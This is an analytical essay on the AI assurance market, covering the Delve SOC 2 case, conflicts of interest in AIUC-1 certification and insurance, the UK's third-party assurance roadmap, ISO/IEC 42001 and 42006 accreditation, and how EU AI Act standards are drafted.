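SOC 2 covers things like who can log in to a system and whether its backups run. It doesn't cover how an AI model behaves, so the Delve case isn't evidence about how accurate AI evaluations are. It also can't show how common bad SOC 2 reports are, since the leaked files came from one vendor. Pawlicki says most suppliers hire credible firms. The AICPA has an interest in saying so, but nothing in the leak contradicts her.

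The Delve case bears on AI assurance because many businesses sell both security and AI assurance. Delve offered help with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, though DeepDelver says it provided this help through outside consultants rather than its software. Schellman works on both kinds of audit, and the AICPA has a joint offering with the company behind AIUC-1. If buyers of AI systems ask for a certificate but don't read what the auditor tested, firms selling assurance will again have reason to compete on speed and price.

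Security controls should be easier to audit than AI behaviour, because an engineer can check in minutes whether a laptop's disk is encrypted. The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports also need a licence and must follow a code of ethics. If DeepDelver is right, auditors still signed hundreds of unreliable reports, and only a leaked spreadsheet exposed them.

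## AIUC-1, a standard whose author also certifies and sells insurance

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 to cover AI agent risks that SOC 2 leaves out. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. The company planned to sell certification, audits and insurance for agents.

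AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Critics say these roles conflict. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest because they would lose money if certified agents failed, but whether they would lose money depends on who pays the claims.

### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which covers wider harms such as biased decisions. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued a few months apart may rest on different requirements. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a group for voice agents. Mindgard sells testing software to companies preparing for the audit, so it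 gains from interest in the standard.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* quotes several requirements. The vendor must install controls that stop an agent from using its tools for unauthorized actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond its intended scope. Outside experts must test those controls at least every three months. The vendor must also have a written plan for outputs that seriously harm customers, with a named person responsible.

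AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, applies the standard to an agent that tries to pay an unauthorized refund. The evidence would include the settings that define which tools the agent may use, any limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and records of what it did. The vendor may also select human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control. A tester then tries to make the agent do something forbidden. The financial institution using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

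The requirement for a harmful-output plan is easier to meet with documents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. Mindgard says the safety area requires testing with real attacks. Both may be right about different requirements, so a buyer needs to ask which ones were tested.

### One certification from start to finish

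Suppose a vendor wants to certify the agent that will process a bank's invoices. The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which tools, data and settings count as part of the agent.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board stricter advice. It proposed a definition of an agent and said an assessment should cover the whole system, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and points where a person must approve an action. It said testing only the underlying model can't establish that a particular deployment is under proper control. AIUC could remove much of the vendor's discretion by making this advice binding in its own standard.

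The vendor also chooses an auditor from the firms AIUC has approved. According to Schellman, the first of these firms, once the vendor has fixed any gaps, AIUC attacks the working agent with scenarios based on real incidents. It looks for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. The auditor then examines the evidence for the full audit, and AIUC issues the certificate.

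Mindgard reports more than 5,000 scenarios, but many are variations on the same attack, so the total is a poor measure of how well the tests suit an invoice agent. A voice agent and an agent that writes code can fail in very different ways.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. A vendor that fails a retest may lose its certificate, but according to Mindgard, AIUC has not published how long the vendor has to fix the fault. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

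AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a change to an AI agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions should trigger a new assessment of whatever the change affects. If the vendor switches models the day after a retest and nobody reassesses the agent, the bank could rely on the old result for almost three months.

The vendor can now buy insurance. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought the first policy, which covers financial losses from an agent's invented answers and from data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, says AIUC bases its insurance prices on the audit.

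### AIUC's roles and their conflicts

According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that combining these functions creates a conflict of interest at every step. The table shows where AIUC's interests could conflict with its judgment.

| AIUC's role | Who else takes part | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | Security leaders and technology companies advise | Requirements that more vendors can pass bring in more customers |
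| Approves auditors | Audit firms apply to AIUC | An auditor that criticizes AIUC's tests may fear for its approval |
| Tests the agent | The vendor provides the agent | Failing an agent may cost AIUC an insurance customer |
| Issues the certificate | The auditor supplies evidence | Refusing a certificate may send the vendor to a competitor |
| Sells insurance | A licensed insurer backs the policy | A sale depends on a certificate that AIUC itself controls |

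These are incentives, and nobody has shown that AIUC passed an agent it should have failed. Still, it is unusual that AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. Outside accreditation bodies check the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. An AIUC-1 auditor therefore must please both the vendor that hires it and AIUC.

Schellman says it works only as an assessor and has no conflicts of interest clouding its conclusions. This avoids the common problem of a consultant auditing its own advice, but Schellman still has a reason to want repeat business. When it announced its partnership with AIUC, Schellman also listed "certification guidance" among its services. Explaining the process to a vendor is harmless, but if Schellman helped a vendor choose controls, it would then be auditing its own advice.

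Combining these roles also has advantages. A company that tests agents every quarter sees new kinds of failure early and can update the standard to address them. If it also sees insurance claims, it can learn which controls failed in practice, information that standard-writers rarely get. Separate companies could share these lessons, but customer confidentiality and commercial rivalry would slow this down.

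Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that bond issuers pay for. TBPN Digest, summarizing an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings. AIUC's founders reject Zeltser's comparison. They argue that a rating agency kept its fee when a bond failed, whereas AIUC suffers when a certified agent fails.

### Who pays when an insured agent fails

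Mindgard gives the most detailed account of the insurance. It says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one such partner. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may receive an extra payment, called a contingent commission, if claims are low.

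Mindgard attributes part of this to unidentified media reports, so it is weaker evidence than a contract or regulatory filing. But it is consistent with other accounts. TBPN Digest says traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and Kvist said "leading insurers" were offering cover, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The public accounts don't disclose AIUC's commission rate or whether it has agreed to bear a share of claims.

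If Mindgard is right, a claim hurts AIUC mainly by reducing its commissions. AIUC gains from certifying an agent that it should fail when

C + K > s × E

where C is what AIUC earns from certification, K is what it earns from the insurance, s is the share of claims it bears, directly or through lower commissions, and E is the claims it should expect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor would pay AIUC $40,000 for certification and $100,000 for insurance. The vendor's agent is weak and has a 20 percent chance of causing a $1 million claim within the year, so expected claims are $200,000. If AIUC refuses to certify it, AIUC earns nothing from this vendor.

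| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Certification income (C) | Insurance income (K) | AIUC's share of expected claims (s × E) | AIUC's expected gain from certifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC pays every claim | $40,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$60,000 |
| AIUC earns a 20% commission | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| AIUC also gets 10% of the premiums left after claims | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
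| AIUC earns a 20% commission and pays 30% of claims | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The founders' reply works in the first row, where AIUC behaves like an ordinary insurer. It fails in the second and does only slightly better in the third, which is closest to the arrangement Mindgard describes. AIUC would have to pay more than 30 percent of claims before certifying this agent became unprofitable. The example leaves out AIUC's costs and assumes that other customers' premiums leave a surplus to share. If claims have already used up that surplus, the contingent commission is zero, and another claim can't reduce it.

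AIUC also risks a larger loss, because the insurer could end the partnership after a run of bad claims and AIUC would then lose its commissions from every policy. Suppose those commissions are worth $1 million a year, a large claim raises the chance of losing the insurer by 10 percentage points, and AIUC would need three years to replace it. The weak agent's 20 percent chance of a claim would then cost AIUC an expected $60,000, enough to cancel the gain in the second row. The insurer could therefore discipline AIUC even if AIUC paid no claims itself, but it would have to notice that the tests were lenient, for example by paying for an occasional independent retest.

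The reply also applies only to agents that somebody insures. Insurance is optional, so AIUC can earn money from certifying an agent whose failures will never lead to a claim on one of its policies. A scandal could still damage the standard's reputation, but the same risk did not prevent the rating agencies' failures.

Even when an agent is insured, the policy may not cover the harm that matters to the public. A biased agent could turn away thousands of people who never learn of the bias and so never sue. If nobody makes a claim, neither AIUC nor the insurer loses money.

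### Losses that claims data may not reveal

Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but AI agents are new, and their worst failures may be rare, very large or widespread. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board to pay more attention to shared dependencies, such as many institutions using the same model or agent platform. It suggested measuring how many institutions share a component, how much money their agents can move, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake.

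Shared components change what an insurer can learn from past claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the agents fail independently, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. After a few years, it will have a fairly good idea of the risk.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing each year and would make every agent fail. The average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer has a 90 percent chance of seeing no claims for ten years. It may then conclude that certified agents are extremely safe and cut its prices. When the flaw appears, the insurer will owe $1 billion.

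AIUC's commissions would make it less cautious than the insurer in this situation. It could collect a contingent commission in every year with low losses and not have to repay any of it after a year with high losses. Spreading the payments over many years would help, as long as the insurer could recover earlier commissions after a disaster. Even that might not be enough for extreme losses, because a once-in-a-century failure may well happen after the people who approved the agents have left.

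An insurer can also protect itself without making agents safer. It can cap each payment, exclude widespread failures or stop offering cover. An insurer that pays at most $1 million has no reason to care whether an accident costs $5 million or $5 billion. The vendor, its customers or the public bear the rest.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that insurers are split on how to treat AI and have no clear standard. Many policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes between customers and insurers over claims. A policy written specifically for AI agents could remove much of that uncertainty, even if its price is partly a guess.

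With so few claims, insurers have to rely heavily on technical tests to set that price. Kvist presented insurers' willingness to offer cover as a sign of confidence in the certification. It does show that they will put some money at risk, but if they set their prices using AIUC's tests, a low premium is not independent evidence that the tests work.

### Underwriters Laboratories and car insurers

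Insurers have paid for safety testing before, with the roles more clearly separated. The electrical engineer William Henry Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who worried about the new electrical equipment in the buildings they insured. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Manufacturers eventually paid for the tests, so UL also had clients it might not want to disappoint.

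But UL didn't sell the insurance. The fire insurers paid when a building burned, whether or not the manufacturer of the faulty wire was their customer, so they had little reason to want an easy test. With AIUC-1, the vendor that wants the certificate is also the customer for the insurance.

Electrical fires were also common enough for insurers to learn from, and a lamp stays the same after it leaves the factory, while an AI system can be given a new model or new instructions. Local electrical codes increasingly required tested equipment, which gave UL's mark legal force that AIUC-1 lacks. UL is therefore better evidence for private testing combined with law than for private testing alone.

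UL has since divided two of its roles between a nonprofit, which writes the standards, and a company called UL Solutions, which tests products. But the nonprofit still controlled UL Solutions when the company's shares began trading in 2024, so it continued to benefit from the company's profits. AIUC could go further by giving AIUC-1 to a body that owns no part of AIUC's business.

Why You Should Join compares AIUC's work to car safety, including seat-belt laws and the crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers fund that institute, and carmakers don't hire it to approve their cars, so it has little to lose by publishing a bad result. In an AI equivalent, several insurers would pay a laboratory to test popular agents and publish the scores of those that did badly. Car insurers also had the help of seat-belt laws, which were public mandates.

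### New auditors, the consortium and the AICPA

AIUC has added several audit firms since Schellman, including Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba. When Sensiba announced its approval, the approval was still provisional because the firm had yet to complete a "witness audit", in which an observer watches a firm carry out a real audit. This checks competence more directly than reviewing an application does.

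Having more auditors makes AIUC less dependent on Schellman, but it also gives vendors more chance to shop for an easy one. AIUC's control of the technical tests limits this problem, because a vendor that switches auditors may get a gentler review of its documents but still faces the same tests. If those tests are weak, though, hiring a stricter auditor may not help much.

The consortium that advises on the standard has also grown. Schellman described it as having more than 60 members when the partnership began. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, later counted more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Many of their employers buy agents and would bear the consequences of a weak standard, so they can balance the influence of companies that sell agents.

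The sellers have influence too. Mindgard lists Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, UiPath and ElevenLabs among those that gave technical advice, and UiPath and ElevenLabs also hold certificates. KPMG certified one of its own agents and said it would join the consortium. None of this shows that members weakened a requirement. To check, outsiders would need to see what each member proposed and which proposals AIUC accepted.

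KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. Lovable had earlier used Delve for its SOC 2 report. In November 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, an accounting software vendor, had joined them. BlackLine called itself the first platform of its kind to be certified, which suggests that vendors already see the certificate as a selling point.

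The AICPA could make the AIUC-1 certificate much more common. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC were offering what they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). It is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to *Journal of Accountancy*.

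A buyer could then learn about a vendor's general security and its agent's behaviour together. Licensed accountants might make the documentary part of the audit more reliable, although the Delve allegations are a reminder that a licence doesn't guarantee careful work. Accountants also need unusual skills to judge whether an attack on an AI agent was a fair test, and they would add little if they simply accepted AIUC's results.

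The partnership creates a new conflict for the AICPA. In April 2026 guidance, the AICPA warned accountants about depending on one software vendor for referrals, and AIUC could become a similar source of work. The AICPA now also has a stake in the success of audits whose quality it helps to oversee. It could reduce the conflict by letting a body outside the partnership choose which of the new audits to re-examine.

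### Whether certified agents fail less often

Nobody has published evidence that they do. The standard is young, and its effects might take years to appear, but companies are already using the certificate to reassure buyers. Most of the available results are about individual tests. KPMG told CFO Dive that the tests of its agent found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show how demanding the tests were.

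A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. If researchers counted only serious accidents, they would also need a large sample. Suppose such accidents affect 2 percent of uncertified agents a year and certification halves the rate. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test.

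Counting near misses, such as a wrong payment that another control stopped, would give an answer sooner. If they affected 20 percent of uncertified agents and 10 percent of certified ones, about 200 agents in each group would be enough. AIUC has urged the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, including which control prevented or limited a loss. The companies in its consortium could start keeping such records for the agents they already use, and share the records with researchers AIUC doesn't pay.

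## The United Kingdom's plan for an AI assurance industry

AIUC approves the auditors who work to its own standard. The British government wants national and professional bodies to vet assessors instead, and it also hopes to build a large new assurance industry. It set out this plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). The plan does not require companies to buy assurance, so it is a test of whether a government can improve private checks while leaving the demand for them to the market.

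### Who counts as an assurance firm

According to the roadmap, the British market had 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what the firms produced, minus the goods and services they used to produce it). Both figures come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the market's size.

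Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group is 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance, and 33 use AI and do assurance in-house. A developer can be a third party when it checks somebody else's system, but the count doesn't show how often that happens. The government concedes that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. DSIT left out universities and nonprofits, including nonprofit evaluators, because they don't sell commercial services. The roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based" assurance firms without explaining how that number relates to the 524.

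The projections for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion, assuming the growth of the past five years continues. The roadmap gives more than £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", but shows no calculation. Reaching the lower figure from £1.01 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 18.5 percent a year, and reaching the higher one about 30.5 percent. I would treat the higher figure as an aspiration. Neither projection measures whether the checks find faults, since a boom in cheap certificates would also count as growth.

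### Four barriers

The government's first concern is quality, because buyers can't tell which services are good. It cites a World Privacy Forum report as evidence that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT had earlier described the same report more carefully, saying that these tools "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics, and a tool that only mentions a bad metric does less damage than one that relies on it.

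Skills are also scarce. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and few people know all four. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train their AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

Assessors often can't get the information they need, as New York's bias auditors found. Companies worry about trade secrets, and some don't keep good records of their own systems. One technical remedy is a secure environment where an assessor can test a model without taking a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted one.

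The remaining barrier is a weak incentive to innovate. New AI capabilities need new tests, but a firm that develops a better test bears the whole cost while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Frontier Economics lists this kind of spillover among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be.

### Why the government chose to start with people

The government considered three ways to raise quality. Certifying AI products was outside the scope of its work.

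| Scheme | What somebody checks | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Employers and clients can recognise a competent assessor | Nobody has agreed what skills the job requires |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms would do the same audit in the same way | Methods are still changing, and certification is slow and costly |
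| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Clients get a mark of quality that other countries may accept | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

The government put people first because it thought the market too immature to certify processes or accredit firms. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and could discourage a firm from changing its method as knowledge improves. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. General requirements for accrediting assurance firms would be hard to write because the firms' work can range from reviewing documents to attacking models.

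The government thought it premature to set up a regulated professional body. It first wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework, which can be useful before experts agree on every test. A certificate or register would follow, probably beginning with auditors.

This order is sensible if bad audits come mainly from incompetence. It does less to improve assessors' incentives, because none of the three schemes changes who chooses and pays the assessor. Gujarat's pollution auditors also held certificates, but they filed many false reports.

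### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Accreditation has nevertheless advanced faster than the new profession, because an international standard for managing AI already existed. That standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS).

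Suppose the vendor of the bank's invoice agent applies for a certificate. The auditor asks how the vendor identifies risks, who is responsible for them, and whether staff follow the procedures. The auditor may ask to see source code or data as evidence that a control works. But the certificate doesn't require the agent to reject a given share of forged invoices, or to pass any other test of its behaviour.

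The rules for certifiers make this limit explicit. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the client may not imply that the certifier has approved a product. The certificate must also identify the version of the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the client applies. A bank that wants to know what the auditor covered should ask for that list.

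When UKAS announced its first accreditation for this work, it overstated what the standard does, describing the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe". Good management may make a system safer, but an audit of management can't ensure that the system is safe.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a July study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the CDT, reports interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. Several criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for covering whether a process exists but not how well the company carries it out. One auditor said a company could comply with some criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount. The certificate would not show which the company had done.

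### How ISO/IEC 42006 and UKAS police the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the firms that issue these certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for anyone who certifies management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the main clauses of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers.

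The strictest clauses separate auditing from advice. A certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". During an audit, it may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. Nor may it suggest that certification will be faster or cheaper if the client hires a particular consultant. This last rule would restrict package deals like those seen in the SOC 2 market.

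Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. Team leaders normally need experience of three AI management audits. Until 2027 they can substitute three information security audits, because few people have led AI management audits.

The standard also requires the client to say, before the audit, what it can't show the auditors for reasons of confidentiality. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must refuse to proceed until the client arranges access. This is stronger than New York City's rules, which don't settle how an auditor gets access. But the certifier has a financial incentive to proceed, because it loses a fee if it refuses.

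UKAS is supposed to catch certifiers that give in to this pressure. In its pilot, it watched certifiers conduct audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. Unlike AIUC, UKAS did not write the standard and does not sell insurance to the companies that pass. Still, auditors are likely to be most careful when they are being observed, and these observed audits were easier to prepare for than Gujarat's unannounced re-checks.

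### BSI's warning and its own position

When ISO/IEC 42006 came out, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and radically different levels of assessment. It noted that AI developers supply many of the UK's assurance services, which raises concerns about independence and rigour. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from developers with a profit motive.

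An assurance firm that also builds AI may understand the technology better than one that only audits, and DSIT points out that developers have the best access to information about their own models. But such a firm may be checking a competitor, a customer or a product built on its own model. ISO/IEC 42006 offers limited protection against these conflicts of interest because it applies only to firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, not to developers that sell bias tests or safety evaluations.

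BSI's warning was also good for its own business. BSI represents the UK in international standards work, convened the British experts who contributed to ISO/IEC 42006, sells copies of the standard, and certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. In November, BSI (2025) repeated the "wild west" warning while announcing that it was the first certifier to receive UKAS accreditation for this work. The warning may be accurate, but BSI was recommending that companies use an accredited certifier when it had just become one.

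### The 2026 consortium

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on June 8, 2026, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for information technology, leads the group, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other core members as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The consortium also has observers.

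techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads a separate industry advisory group. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it says it will ensure that "the companies building, buying and deploying AI" have a voice throughout the process. It also wants industry's insights to inform every part of the work.

Several members could gain from what the consortium recommends. BCS had called for registering AI assurance professionals before the government adopted the idea, and a professional body may well run the register. More demand for accredited certificates would bring work to BSI and UKAS. UKAS also has to judge BSI's performance as a certifier while serving with it on the consortium.

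The sharpest conflict of interest concerns access to information. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five workstreams, one of which will set out what information assessors need for each type of check. Many of techUK's members would be opening their systems to assessors, so they have a reason to prefer a short list. But they also know what records exist and what would endanger security, and companies are more likely to follow voluntary guidance they helped write. No AI developer has a core seat, so industry can advise on the list without deciding it alone.

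I found no published rules on how consortium members must declare interests or when they must stand aside. BCS's announcement and its page about the consortium describe the members and their tasks but mention no such rules. The planned code of ethics will cover independence, but it is meant for assurance practitioners, not the people drafting it. The organisers of Australia's age-check trial published a register of interests, and the consortium could do the same. It could also publish industry's comments on the access list alongside the final list.

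### Whether demand can replace legal duties

Groves and colleagues found that practitioners expected both regulation and market forces to turn assurance into a profession. If governments deregulate, companies lose legal compliance as a reason to pay for assurance, but they may still pay for it to protect their reputations, win customers or reassure investors. techUK says that investors, insurers and purchasing departments have begun to ask for evidence of assurance.

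These reports come from people who would benefit from a bigger market. Buyers' statements are also only weak evidence of what they'll pay for. In a BSI survey, 63 percent of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them, but only 22 percent of business leaders said their own organisation had an established AI governance programme. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already need certification before sale. People who believe that have little reason to reward a company for getting certified voluntarily.

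Some of the existing demand also comes from foreign laws. DSIT cites research by British regulators showing that more UK buyers seeking assurance look to New York City's bias audit law and the EU AI Act, which relies on European harmonised standards. The British market is therefore not a clear example of assurance growing without legal duties.

Demand for assurance can probably fund courses, certificates and a professional association, but I doubt that it can keep standards high by itself. Some interviewees feared that weak standards would reduce assurance to a symbolic exercise, and the SOC 2 market shows that buyers may insist on a report without reading it. A voluntary register has a similar weakness, because an assessor who is struck off can keep trading as long as clients don't check. Doctors and lawyers who are struck off can't do that so easily, because the law restricts who may practise.

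Government purchasing could create dependable demand for AI assurance without a new statute. DSIT has developed AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for companies, and said in 2024 that it hoped to build the tool into public procurement. A department could also refuse to buy high-risk AI unless a registered assessor had independently audited it. This requirement would not reach companies that never sell to the state.

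### What existed by December 2026

The accreditation of certifiers is the most complete part of the plan. UKAS has finished its pilot and now handles applications routinely. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported in March that ISOQAR had joined BSI in gaining accreditation, and LRQA has also announced its accreditation.

Certification of individuals has begun too, though only for work on ISO/IEC 42001. The roadmap had noted the lack of any UKAS-accredited organisation issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, received accreditation in August to certify people who audit AI management systems or help companies set them up. At that point, the consortium had not yet agreed what skills an AI assessor needs.

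The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money appears to have gone to NPL. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement notice, records that DSIT awarded NPL a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative supplier. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. In late September, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

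NPL may still be a good choice. It is the national laboratory for measurement, and its contract, which runs until March 2030, covers researching how to evaluate AI systems and helping companies validate new assurance products. If NPL can develop repeatable tests, re-checks like Gujarat's would become possible for more kinds of AI risk.

The professional scheme, which the government put first, is the least finished. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting on September 28, describes the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs as still under way. The consortium has until about June 2027 to deliver these and a process for registering assessors.

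## How the European Union's AI standards are written, and by whom

The British plan leaves companies free to ignore AI standards, but the European Union has given private standards a role in its law. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and private standards bodies write much of the technical detail. This is a test of the argument that private bodies can write rules faster than legislatures. So far they haven't, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were late.

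### How a private standard gains legal force

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the software, but it doesn't specify how many tests to run or how much bias is allowed. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985. Lawmakers set "essential requirements" and leave the details to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests to support a law.

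The European Commission first sends a request to a standards body, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It requested AI standards in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and sent a revised request in 2025. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

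CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Its working groups draft the standards by consensus, which means that no important group keeps up a serious objection, though unanimity isn't required. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they don't draft the text or vote.

A finished draft then goes out for public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. After that, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote. Each takes the position its national "mirror committee" has agreed.

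The Commission then uses a checklist to assess whether the standard matches the law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether somebody else could reproduce its tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Only this last step gives the standard legal force. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. The European Parliament and national governments can still object to a published standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw it.

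### Which systems a company can check itself

Under Article 43 of the Act, developers of most high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and grading students, assess their own compliance. Unlike New York City, the EU doesn't make employers hire an independent auditor for their hiring software, although its requirements cover much more than the city's impact ratios.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, follow a different rule. The developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an outside assessor that a government has designated. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products, and these often involve a notified body too.

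A new standard can therefore remove an outside check on a biometric system. A company could help write a standard, check its own product against it and be presumed to comply, and no outsider would examine the product unless a regulator investigated. The content of the standards and who drafts them therefore matter more than they would if an independent assessor checked every product.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

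A vendor might find that its hiring software advances Black women at 0.7 times the rate of the most-selected group. Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable.

JTC 21 has to turn that word into instructions. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026.

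The drafters had to decide whose risk the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation. Suppose correcting a flaw in its hiring software would cost a vendor €300,000, while leaving it alone would cost €100,000 in complaints and lost sales. A vendor that considers only its own risk would leave the flaw alone. Under the AI Act, the harm to rejected applicants counts even if it costs the vendor nothing.

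The standard's writers also had to choose between setting a limit and prescribing a procedure. A standard could set a minimum ratio, such as the four-fifths rule's 0.8, or it could require the vendor to measure the gap, try to reduce it and record why it accepts what remains. The vendor fails if the minimum is fixed at 0.8, but it could pass under the procedure by keeping good records.

Standards bodies tend to prefer prescribing procedures to requiring outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, admitted to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that this makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a company could complete every required step against bias and still sell a harmful system.

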